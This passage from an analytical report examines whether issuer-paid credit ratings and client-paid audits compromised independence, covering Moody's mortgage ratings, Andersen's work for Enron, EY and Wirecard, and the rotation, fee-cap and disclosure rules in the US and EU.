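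Some evidence also supports Mathis and colleagues' prediction that reputation stops disciplining an agency when complex products bring in much of its income. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of Moody's bond ratings from 1980 to 2010. Structured finance was Moody's largest source of revenue between 2000 and 2008, and structured products had unusually high default rates compared with other bonds of the same rating. But these products were also newer and harder to assess, so the revenue may not have caused the difference.

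### House prices, regulation and staffing

The main alternative to the fee explanation is that the agencies made an honest mistake about housing. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the Commission that in early 2007 Moody's still believed the mortgage securities it had rated were sufficiently protected against losses. Weill was a senior Moody's manager and had an obvious interest in saying so, but many people outside the agencies made the same mistake. The Commission found that the agencies and banks had expected good loans elsewhere to offset losses in one region. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

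Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the supposedly safest CDO tranches and suffered some of the largest losses on them. Banks that knew the ratings were false would have had good reason to sell those tranches. Their losses are therefore fairly strong evidence of honest error, although their employees earned bonuses on deal volume and may not have looked very hard for problems.

An honest mistake about housing would explain why the agency's model was too optimistic, but not why the agency gave more generous ratings than the model supported, or why important clients received better ratings. The desire for fees could also have contributed to the mistake. Nobody could check the correlation assumption in advance, so an agency that wanted a bank's business could easily persuade itself that an optimistic figure was reasonable.

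The Senate subcommittee found that rules tying banks and other investors to highly rated assets also created pressure for inflated ratings. Efing and Hau cite a count of at least 44 SEC rules that used ratings in 2008. An investor who must hold highly rated securities but also wants a good return may prefer a generous rating to an accurate one.

Making investors pay would not remove the pressure to give favorable ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade corporate bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades can help investors earn more without holding extra capital against the risk.

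But who pays still seems to matter. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite research by Cornaggia and Cornaggia, who found that Moody's was slower to reflect bad news than Rapid Ratings, a small agency that charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were most generous for bonds on the edge of investment grade, where a lower rating would have stopped regulated investors from buying them. This suggests that regulation makes certain grades especially valuable, and that agencies are more willing to give those grades when issuers pay them.

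The agencies also had too few people for the work. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reports that Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 for every working day. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite a study by Owusu-Ansah which found that Moody's downgrades followed general house-price indices much more closely than private information about particular deals. One would expect this if analysts weren't examining the deals carefully.

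Moody's could have afforded more staff. Becker and Milbourn report that its revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007. But the banks that paid for ratings wanted good grades quickly and had little reason to demand more thorough work. The payment model was therefore partly responsible for thin staffing, although an agency might have skimped on staff to save money whoever was paying.

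### Did the ratings still work?

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model. The think tank points out that mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings had lower default rates over ten years, even through the crisis, so the ratings still ranked them correctly.

However, ratings can rank securities correctly and still be severely inflated. Investors and regulators relied on AAA to mean very low risk, not just lower risk than BBB. If 10% of AAA securities and 30% of BBB securities default, the order is right, but the AAA investors have been badly misled. Much of the ranking also follows from the structure of the deals. Within a deal, the lower tranches absorb losses before the higher ones, so even a careless agency would rank them correctly.

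The corporate bond record is a better defence. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite work by Mason and Rosner showing that most of the rating mistakes involved structured products and that the same mistakes did not occur for corporate bonds. Issuers paid the same agencies to rate both, so issuer payment alone was not enough to cause a collapse on this scale.

Even so, corporate clients had less power over the agencies. A company could not avoid a poor rating by refusing to pay, because Moody's and S&P could rate its bonds from public accounts. But the issuer of a structured product could prevent a rating by withholding information about the deal, as Becker and Milbourn explain. Each corporate client also brought in far less business than a bank that arranged many CDOs.

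Payment has some effect on corporate ratings too. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower to downgrade a company when the downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, especially if the company was one of the agencies' most profitable clients.

### How large a part the fees played

No study isolates how much of the failure was due to fees, and estimates differ widely. Jiang and colleagues found an increase of a fifth of a rating category, and Becker and Milbourn, as well as Efing and Hau, also measured modest effects. Effects of that size cannot explain downgrades of up to ten notches. But these studies compared agencies, industries or clients with one another, so they would miss any leniency common to all of them.

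Griffin and Tang's estimate of eight notches covers every departure from the agency's model and default limits, whatever the reason, so it overstates the effect of fees if some of those departures were honest mistakes. It could also understate the effect, because commercial pressure may have influenced the model itself.

An agency paid by investors would have had the same poor data on falling house prices, and many of its customers would have wanted AAA securities to satisfy their regulators. It would probably have rated many mortgage securities too highly, and these would still have failed together when the housing market fell. But it would have had less reason to enlarge AAA tranches beyond what its model allowed, or to favour the banks with the most business. Issuer fees were therefore probably a substantial cause of the inflated ratings, but the mistake about housing does more to explain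 why so many ratings failed at once.

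## How did auditors come to depend on their clients, and did the money change their opinions?

In the 1980s and 1990s the largest accounting firms built large consulting businesses and sold consulting to some of the companies they audited. When Enron collapsed in 2001, critics blamed consulting fees for the failure of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Researchers have since compared companies that bought a lot of non-audit services from their auditor with companies that bought little, and their results conflict.

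### How consulting grew

Consulting and similar services provided 13% of the largest audit firms' US revenue in 1981 and about half by 1999, according to the SEC's 2000 rule, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. From 1993 to 1999, consulting revenue grew by an average of 26% a year, while audit revenue grew by 9% a year.

Firms did most of this consulting for companies they did not audit. In 1999 the five largest firms earned 10% of their revenue from consulting for the public companies they audited, and almost three-quarters of those companies bought no consulting from them. But some audit clients paid their auditor more for consulting than for the audit. Their share was at most 1.5% up to 1997 and had reached 4.6% by 1999.

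The SEC also heard that firms were selling audits cheaply, sometimes at a loss, to win consulting work. Suppose a firm charges $900,000 for an audit that costs it $1 million, and makes a $500,000 profit on consulting for the same company. If the auditor upsets the managers, they can cancel the consulting and keep the audit, and the firm then loses $100,000 a year. A guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, *Make Audits Pay*, taught auditors to become "business advisers" to the companies they audited. It described such an adviser as "a client advocate", which is hard to reconcile with an auditor's duty to the public.

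Some services create a conflict regardless of the fee. An auditor who keeps a client's books or values one of its important assets later has to check their own work.

Meanwhile, auditors had less to fear from lawsuits. John Coffee, a law professor, told the SEC that several legal changes since 1994 had made it harder and less worthwhile for investors to sue them. In 1994, for example, the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits for aiding and abetting securities fraud, and a 1995 law generally limited an auditor's liability to its own share of the damage.

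Opponents of the SEC's rule replied that companies had always paid their auditors and that Congress had accepted this. The SEC answered that tolerating one unavoidable conflict did not mean Congress approved of avoidable ones. But in 2000 the Journal of Accountancy reported that the House Commerce Committee was waiting for the SEC to supply evidence that consulting caused audit failures. The SEC had no such proof but went ahead. It restricted certain services, left many others legal, and from February 2001 required most public companies to disclose what they paid their auditor for other work.

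### Andersen's work for Enron

Enron was one of the few companies that paid its auditor, Andersen, more for consulting than for the audit. In 2000 it paid about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to a July 2002 U.S. Senate report. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, the checking that a company normally does itself for its managers. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit".

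The disputed accounting mostly involved special purpose entities, companies or partnerships set up for a particular deal. Enron could keep such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and kept an investment worth at least 3% of the entity's assets at risk throughout. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes how Enron broke this rule. In 1997 Enron could not find an outside investor to buy a pension fund's stake in their joint venture, so Chewco, a partnership managed by an Enron employee, bought the stake almost entirely with borrowed money. Chewco therefore failed the 3% test, but Enron kept the venture's debts off its balance sheet anyway. Correcting this error and a similar one in November 2001 removed $508 million, or about 19%, from the profits Enron had reported for 1997 to 2000.

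Other entities, called the Raptors, were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. Suppose Enron owns $100 million of shares in an internet company, and a Raptor promises to cover any fall in their value. If the shares drop to $40 million, the Raptor owes Enron $60 million. But the Raptor's main asset is Enron stock that came from Enron, so Enron is in effect paying itself. Enron's accounts show no loss, although it is $60 million poorer. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings.

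Andersen helped to design these transactions and approved them. Powers and colleagues found that it billed Enron $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on Chewco and on the LJM partnerships, which Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed. Their committee, which belonged to Enron's own board, saw only some of Andersen's working papers and could not tell whether the Chewco error came from carelessness, bad judgment or self-interest. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm had simply been wrong about one of the LJM deals.

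Carl Bass worked in the Andersen group that advised the firm's other auditors on difficult accounting questions. He began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* describes his emails about a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster and a $100 million loss that he thought it should have reported. The team auditing Enron overruled him on the Blockbuster deal. It also wrote memos that falsely said he supported aspects of the Raptors, and corrected them only in late 2001.

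Enron's managers complained about Bass to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account. An Andersen executive wrote in a note, "Client sees need to replace Carl", and in March 2001 Andersen took Bass off Enron's work. Bass was puzzled that Enron knew his colleagues had consulted him about the Raptors; somebody at Andersen had presumably told Enron about the internal disagreement.

A month earlier, Andersen's leaders had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News, they considered Fastow's conflicts of interest, estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided that they could manage the risks. Berardino later denied that the fees had made Andersen less vigilant, CFO magazine reported.

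Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversaw the audit, gave Andersen little support against the managers. The U.S. Senate report found that none of the members it interviewed had telephoned Andersen. A senator asked Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman for more than a decade, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no, and that an auditor who did "would not last very long".

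Bass's removal is good evidence that Enron had power over its auditor, but much weaker evidence that the power came from consulting. A client paying $25 million a year for an audit alone could have made the same demand. Enron's $52 million in fees came to less than $2,000 for each of Andersen's 28,000 U.S. employees, but losing Enron would have been a disaster for Duncan and the Houston office. The SEC had warned in 2000 that a firm's interests could differ from those of its partners and local offices.

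### The destroyed documents

On 16 October 2001, Enron announced a large loss and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, and the SEC opened an inquiry the next day. Over the following days, an Andersen lawyer, Nancy Temple, sent a member of the Enron team the firm's policy on keeping and discarding documents and told the firm's crisis-response team to follow it. Duncan then told everyone working on Enron to do the same, according to *Significant Meaninglessness*, a commentary on the later court case. Staff destroyed many Enron papers.

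A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies in August. It had begun to break up before the verdict. Its rival Deloitte & Touche had already announced that it would hire about 2,000 Andersen employees, including nearly 200 partners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White-Collar Prosecutions May Face Higher Hurdle*. Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit and created the PCAOB.

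The Supreme Court overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005, when the firm had about 200 employees left in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone at Andersen knew they were doing wrong. Legal experts cited by the New York Times said the ruling did not settle whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. The case was also only about the documents, so neither the verdict nor its reversal shows whether Enron's fees influenced the audits.

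### What studies of audit fees found

The SEC's disclosure rule gave researchers public figures on non-audit fees for many companies. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) compared these figures with signs that managers had adjusted their companies' profits.

One sign is a profit that barely meets or beats stock analysts' forecasts. Another is large discretionary accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands, such as an allowance for customers who may never pay. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its business, and call the rest discretionary. Companies that paid their auditor more for non-audit services showed more of both signs, while those that paid more for the audit itself showed less.

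The results were mixed. An earlier version of the study, *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Non-Audit Services and Earnings Quality*, found no link between non-audit services and meeting other earnings targets. Still, investors seem to have been somewhat worried. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to underperform their peers on the stock market the day they disclosed the fees, which the researchers called "modest evidence".

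DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers fear these warnings because they can scare off lenders, so an auditor that wanted to protect its fees might withhold one. They found no significant link between these opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees.

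*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, a study of manufacturers in financial trouble, also found no link between non-audit fees and warnings. But companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning, the opposite of what one would expect if auditors were protecting those fees. Auditors may do more work, and charge more for it, when a company is in trouble.

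*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. It found no significant evidence that companies had more restatements if they hired their auditor to design financial information systems or do internal auditing, services that Sarbanes-Oxley later banned. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax work had fewer restatements, but those that paid more for unspecified other services had somewhat more. Palmrose had argued against the SEC's rule in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, while holding a professorship named after the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. This is not a reason to dismiss the study, though it is the kind of tie the study examined.

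### Why the answers differ

These studies measured different kinds of audit failure, which carry different risks for the auditor. If an auditor gives no warning and the company goes bankrupt six months later, everyone can see the mistake, but an auditor who accepts a slightly low estimate of unpaid bills will probably never be challenged over it. Auditors who want to please a client should therefore give in on accruals well before going-concern opinions. That fits the findings of Frankel and DeFond and their colleagues, and also the theory that auditors' bias is unintended, since estimates leave more room for wishful thinking.

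But accruals are also the least reliable measure. A company that is growing fast or buying competitors may have unusual accruals and also need a lot of consulting, even if its auditor is strict. Researchers can adjust for growth and similar factors only as well as their data allow. The link Frankel and colleagues found may therefore have little to do with leniency.

Restatements are better evidence that the accounts were wrong, but they cover only the errors that somebody discovered. Enron did not restate its accounts until November 2001, so a researcher using restatements a year earlier would have counted its audits as sound.

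According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?*, earlier research measured an auditor's dependence on a client largely by non-audit fees as a share of all the fees the client paid it. On this measure, a company that pays $25 million for its audit and buys nothing else scores zero, while one that pays $100,000 for an audit and $200,000 for tax advice scores 67%. But the auditor would surely be more afraid of losing the first company.

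Studies that find no link can also miss real harm. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out that the usual measures may be too weak to detect an effect, or the damage may be limited to a small group of companies. The second explanation seems quite plausible, because few companies bought large amounts of consulting from their auditors in the 1990s, and an average over thousands of ordinary audits could easily hide a few cases like Enron.

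Together, the studies make it unlikely that consulting fees corrupted audits in general. They provide much less evidence about the effect of the audit fee itself, because every company studied paid its own auditor.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash and half of its revenue did not exist. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had given it clean audit opinions for more than a decade, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). In the later years of that period, stricter European law limited the non-audit services an auditor could sell to a listed company.

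In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, ruled that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", though EY could still renew existing contracts (Accounting Today, *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). APAS also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 (The Millennial Source, *Germany's APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY*, 2023). The regulator did not decide whether EY had acted deliberately or negligently.

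EY blamed "collusive fraud". Deception certainly made the audits harder than Andersen's work for Enron, where the auditors had helped design the deals and argued about them among themselves. But auditors are supposed to look for false figures, and missing cash is one of the easier things to find because they can ask the bank directly. An auditor also could not easily convince itself that a missing €1.9 billion was in an account, because a bank balance does not depend on judgment as the value of a Raptor's promise might.

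Weak checking therefore best explains why the deception lasted so long. Fees may have contributed if EY was reluctant to challenge a client it wanted to keep, but the regulator's decision does not establish that. An auditor can also stop asking hard questions simply because it has known a client for ten years.

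## Do rotation, fee disclosure and bans on other services make auditors more independent?

The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* left companies paying for their own audits but tried to reduce the pressure this puts on auditors. The European Union passed its own version in 2014. Both restrict what else an auditor may sell to a company it audits, and both require the partners in charge of an audit to change periodically, but only the EU limits how long an audit firm can stay. These rules probably help somewhat, though most of the evidence for them is weak. The best evidence supports requiring companies to change audit firms, which the United States has never done.

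### Banned services and the 70% cap

The American act bars an audit firm from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, or doing its actuarial work or internal auditing. The firm also can't act as the client's manager, recruiter, broker, investment adviser or lawyer. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, the rules that the SEC (2003) wrote to carry out the act list ten categories of banned services. In providing most of these services, the auditor would be checking its own work or arguing the client's case. The firm may still sell ordinary tax advice and other unlisted services if the client's audit committee approves them first.

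The rules also cover individual partners, who may depend on one client far more than their firm does. Under the SEC's rules, a firm is not independent of a client if one of its audit partners is paid for selling that client anything other than audit, review and attest services.

The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 has applied since June 2016 to "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Its list of banned services is longer and includes tax advice, payroll and work on the client's financing or investment strategy. Member states may allow some tax and valuation work if its effect on the accounts is immaterial. The ban covers the auditor's whole network, which matters because each of the largest accounting firms is a group of national partnerships.

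The EU caps fees for the non-audit services that remain legal. Once an audit firm has sold such services to a client for three years in a row, it can charge no more for them the next year than 70% of the average audit fee over those three years. Services that the law requires do not count towards the limit. If this cap had applied to Enron in 2000, and its three previous audits had also cost $25 million each, Andersen could have charged it at most $17.5 million for other work that year instead of $27 million.

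The cap limits fees for other services relative to the audit fee, but it doesn't limit the auditor's dependence on the client. A company that pays €20 million for its audit can buy another €14 million of services from the auditor, and it can raise the cap by paying more for the audit.

Under the regulation, if one client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for three years running, the firm must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays above 15%, the firm can continue auditing that client for at most two more years. This threshold is high, because a firm can gain from favoring a client with a much smaller share if discovery is unlikely. The test is useful mainly for small audit firms. Enron's fees, for example, would have reached 15% only at a firm with less than about $350 million in total fees, and Andersen was far larger.

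There is little direct evidence that the bans improved audits. Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between restatements and two of the banned services in the years before the bans. Comparing audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of the bans, because they coincided with a new oversight board, new duties for managers and the collapse of Andersen. The case for the bans therefore rests mostly on logic, and it is strong for bookkeeping and valuation but weaker for services that threaten independence only through the revenue they bring in.

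The bans also limit companies' choice of auditor. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that two members of a company's audit committee had complained that the independence rules left them no choice of auditor. A large multinational can realistically use only the four biggest firms. If one is its current auditor, a second runs its accounting software and a third values its acquisitions, only the fourth can take over the audit without first giving up other work.

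Albuquerque (2025), the EU commissioner for financial services, said in *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque* that despite the bans, firms auditing public-interest entities in the EU earn an average of 67% of their revenue from non-audit services. Much of that money presumably comes from companies the firms do not audit, so the figure does not prove a conflict. But a firm may want to stay on good terms with a company it audits if it hopes to sell it consulting later.

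### Changing the partner or changing the firm

Neither the bans on other services nor the cap affects the audit fee itself, which is often the larger sum. Rotation can affect it, depending on whether the audit partner or the whole firm has to leave.

| Who must leave | Longest stay | Minimum time away |
|---|---|---|
| US: lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| US: other partners with a large role in the audit | 7 years | 2 years |
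| US: the audit firm | No limit | None |
| EU: key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU: the audit firm | 10 years, or up to 20 with a public tender or 24 with joint auditors | 4 years |

Regulators count the years strictly. In one example from the SEC's staff, a partner leads a company's audit for three years, moves to another firm, and wins the same company as a client there. That partner can lead the audit for only two more years, because the company would not be getting a fresh look. The CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators, advises that a firm that returns after less than four years away should continue its earlier count of years.

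The European limit still lets a company keep the same audit firm for 20 years in countries that allow the extension, because the current auditor can bid in the tender. An audit regulator can add up to two more years in exceptional cases. Board Agenda's *Europe's new experiment* (2017) found that countries used these options differently. Germany withdrew the extension after the Wirecard scandal.

A new partner has no friendships with the client's managers and no earlier decisions to defend, but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Firm rotation also reduces how much the firm would lose if the client left. If an audit brings in $1 million of profit a year and the firm discounts future profits at 8% a year, a client it could keep forever would be worth $12.5 million. With ten years left, the client would be worth $6.7 million, and with one year left, less than $1 million. A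 client's threat to change auditors should therefore influence the firm less as the end of its term approaches.

Research offers little support for partner rotation. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes two studies of American audits, one in *Auditing: A Journal of Practice and Theory* and the other in *The Accounting Review*. They found no significant decline in the quality of companies' reporting over a partner's five-year term, and little or no evidence that a new partner improved it. The study in *Auditing* also found some signs that quality fell when a new partner took over, perhaps because the new partner knew less about the client.

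Every partner in these studies had to leave after five years, so the results do not show that partners could safely stay for 20. Familiarity might do the most harm in the later years, and five years may be short enough to prevent it. The studies are also poor evidence about firm rotation, because the audit firm kept the client and the fee throughout.

Italy offers a better test. It has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, and for most of that time a firm could serve three terms of three years each, with hope of reappointment until the last term. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta compared the terms in their 2016 paper *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* and found that the accounts were more conservative in the last one, which suggests that auditors became stricter once they could not be reappointed.

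This is fairly direct evidence that the hope of keeping a client affects an auditor's judgment. The client still paid the audit firm in the last term but could no longer reward it with another term. But auditors also know a company better by the seventh year, which may account for some of the difference.

Cameran and other colleagues measured the costs of the Italian rule in a 2015 paper, *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* Incoming firms charged about 16% less than normal in their first year, although they worked more hours. They later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Outgoing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their last year. Audited accounts were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years.

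A new auditor has to learn where a company's risks lie, and a manager with something to hide may find a newcomer easier to fool. To limit the loss of knowledge, the EU regulation requires the outgoing firm to share its earlier reports to the audit committee with its successor. If the Italian results hold elsewhere, audits under firm rotation are weaker at the start of a term and stricter at the end. A short limit could then easily do more harm than good, because three weak years are 30% of a ten-year term but 60% of a five-year one.

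Rotation also needs enough firms to rotate among. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, finds that the number of auditors and audit firms in the EU has fallen significantly and that a few large firms still dominate the market. The 2014 reform was supposed to increase competition, though it did not necessarily cause the decline.

### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

In 2002, Congress considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms. Treasury & Risk's *A new spin for audit* (2011) reports that, after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry, Congress required only partners and staff to rotate. It adds that perhaps one or two of the 500 largest American companies regularly changed firms by choice at the time. Congress also ordered a study of firm rotation from its investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, which concluded in 2003 that rotation might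 not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent. Large audit firms, which had an interest in a high estimate, had told the agency that a change of auditor would raise the cost of the first year's audit by more than 20%.

The PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, reopened the question of auditor independence in 2011 because the board's inspectors kept finding auditors who seemed too eager to please their clients. According to Treasury & Risk, Doty cited auditors who had let clients backdate major contracts, and one case in which a company changed its rules to avoid retracting an earnings announcement.

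The board asked for public comment and received more than 600 letters, most of them against the idea. Companies and audit firms objected that it would be expensive and that auditors' knowledge of the client would be lost. The board had also weakened its own case by acknowledging that a preliminary analysis showed no correlation between how long a firm had served a client and how many problems inspectors found. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who, with two colleagues, had compared partner rotation and firm rotation, told Treasury & Risk that moving from partner to firm rotation would gain little.

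In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but early the next year Doty said the board was no longer working on the idea, so the United States gave up on firm rotation without trying it. The opponents had a reasonable point about costs, but the lack of a correlation supported them less than it seemed to. Companies with honest managers may keep their auditors for decades while troubled companies change theirs often, which could hide any harm from long relationships.

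### Auditors who go to work for their clients

An auditor who hopes for a job with a client has a reason to be agreeable and, once hired, will know how former colleagues plan their checks. American law therefore imposes a cooling-off period. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* explains that an audit firm loses its independence if a member of the audit team too soon takes a senior job at the client that involves financial reporting. The rule covers anyone who worked on the audit in the year before the current audit began.

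In practice the wait can be well over a year. If the audit of a company's 2026 accounts began on 1 March 2026, someone who becomes its finance chief in October 2026 must have left the audit team before March 2025, about 19 months earlier. Otherwise the company needs a new auditor. In the EU, a key audit partner must wait two years.

Studies of the period before the American rule differ on how much harm these moves did. In 2004 Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams reported that companies with former partners of their audit firm as executives or directors had larger unexplained accruals. A year later, Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell found no sign that accounts were worse at companies that had hired a financial executive straight from their auditor. If Menon and Williams are right, a short wait may not be enough, since a former partner can keep friends at the firm for much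 longer than a year. But the rule imposes little burden, so even a small benefit could justify it.

### Audit committees that hire the auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley was also meant to take the choice of auditor away from managers. A listed company's audit committee must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The committee's members are directors who may not accept consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The committee must also approve every service the auditor sells to the company, apart from some very small ones.

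In the EU, a company runs a tender for its auditor and can't exclude firms merely because they have a small market share. Shareholders usually vote on the appointment after the audit committee has recommended at least two candidates and explained which it prefers.

The audit committee addresses the source of the conflict more directly than the other safeguards, because it takes the power to hire and dismiss the auditor away from the managers whose figures the auditor checks. But Enron's audit committee did not question much. For a study published in 2010, Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors. The auditors thought that committees had become more active and expert since 2002, yet many said that managers still had the most influence over which firm the company hired. This is not surprising, since directors meet a few times a year and managers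 deal with the auditor constantly. The sample is small, but auditors have little reason to invent such a weakness.

Independent directors may also share some of the managers' interests, because they often own shares and they dislike announcing bad results. Having the committee choose the auditor therefore protects the auditor better from an angry finance chief than from a whole board that would prefer not to know about problems.

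### What readers can do with published fees

Since 2003 the SEC has required companies to publish what they paid their auditor in each of the last two years, in four categories: audit, audit-related work, tax and everything else. Shareholders can use the figures when they vote on the auditor. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, generally recommends voting against an auditor whose fees for other services exceed its total fees for audit, audit-related work and routine tax returns. A company that paid $7 million for those three and $8 million for other services would exceed that threshold. Companies may also buy less consulting from their auditor because they expect questions about it.

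Investors will find it much harder to use the fee figures to correct the accounts. An investor who learns that a company paid its auditor $8 million for consulting can't tell whether to subtract 1%, 10% or nothing from the reported profit. Researchers with data on thousands of companies have not agreed on what high non-audit fees mean, so a single shareholder is unlikely to work it out. The figures also omit what may matter most, such as how much the audit partner's career depends on the client.

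Disclosure might even make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had estimators guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely gave each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers earned more for high guesses knew about that incentive.

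Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimator did not know about their incentive, and about $24 when the estimator did. The estimators allowed for some of the bias, but not enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 without disclosure to about $18 with it, and estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who did not.

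Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may feel that exaggeration is fair once the other person has been warned, an effect known as moral licensing. They may also exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect. The experiment can't easily separate the two, but estimators are worse off in both cases.

An audit differs from this game in ways that should reduce the effect. Auditors have legal duties and can lose their licences, and they give an opinion on somebody else's figures instead of naming a number. They can't easily exaggerate a clean opinion to offset the doubts they expect from readers. Moral licensing could still occur, for example if a partner feels that publishing the fees and getting the committee's approval has dealt with the conflict. Nobody has shown that fee disclosure made audits worse, and it has at least let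 researchers study the question. But it is a poor substitute for removing a conflict, because the auditor's incentives remain and readers can't calculate how much to correct for them.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators began reviewing the independence rules in late 2025 but have not yet changed them. *SEC's Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes* (Sibayan, 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC was considering new rules on conflicts between auditors and clients. In June 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied that the SEC meant to weaken the rules. According to Ho, Hohl wanted rules suited to a market in which private equity firms buy stakes in accounting firms and both auditors and companies use AI.

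The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) describes Hohl's plan. The SEC's staff would first update their published answers to common questions, then work with the PCAOB to align its rules with the SEC's, and then perhaps revise the SEC's own rules, with no proposal before 2027. The PCAOB still uses independence standards that it adopted as a stopgap in 2003. Hohl said in May that the board did not need its own rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists a proposal on the subject for the first quarter of 2027. Removing duplicate rules could weaken the requirements if the board's version is stricter on some point.

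A separate SEC proposal would reduce what auditors have to check. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, larger listed companies have needed an auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls as well as on their accounts. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that the SEC wants to exempt companies with less than $2 billion of publicly traded shares, up from the current $700 million, and all newly listed companies for five years. About 1,700 more companies would be exempt. Accounting firms are fighting the plan, which could cost them more than $400 million in fees. They may well be right that the checks are valuable, but they also have a financial stake in the outcome.

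The EU has decided not to change its main rules. In September 2025 Albuquerque said there was no compelling case for far-reaching changes, because feedback suggested that the 2014 reform had improved audit quality, independence and competition. Feedback is weaker evidence than a comparison of audits, and the claim about competition is in tension with Thomadakis's finding that a few firms still dominate. Albuquerque was less satisfied with how member states supervise auditors. Only some national regulators can seize documents, and some lack the experienced staff to inspect enough audits. The European Commission held a consultation on supervision in April 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?* (2026).

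## What does a public oversight board add?

Rotation and limits on consulting give an auditor less reason to please a client. An oversight board makes it more likely that someone will notice when the auditor does so anyway, although the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The board's inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which shareholders never see, and the board can punish audit firms whose work falls short.

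### When auditors reviewed one another

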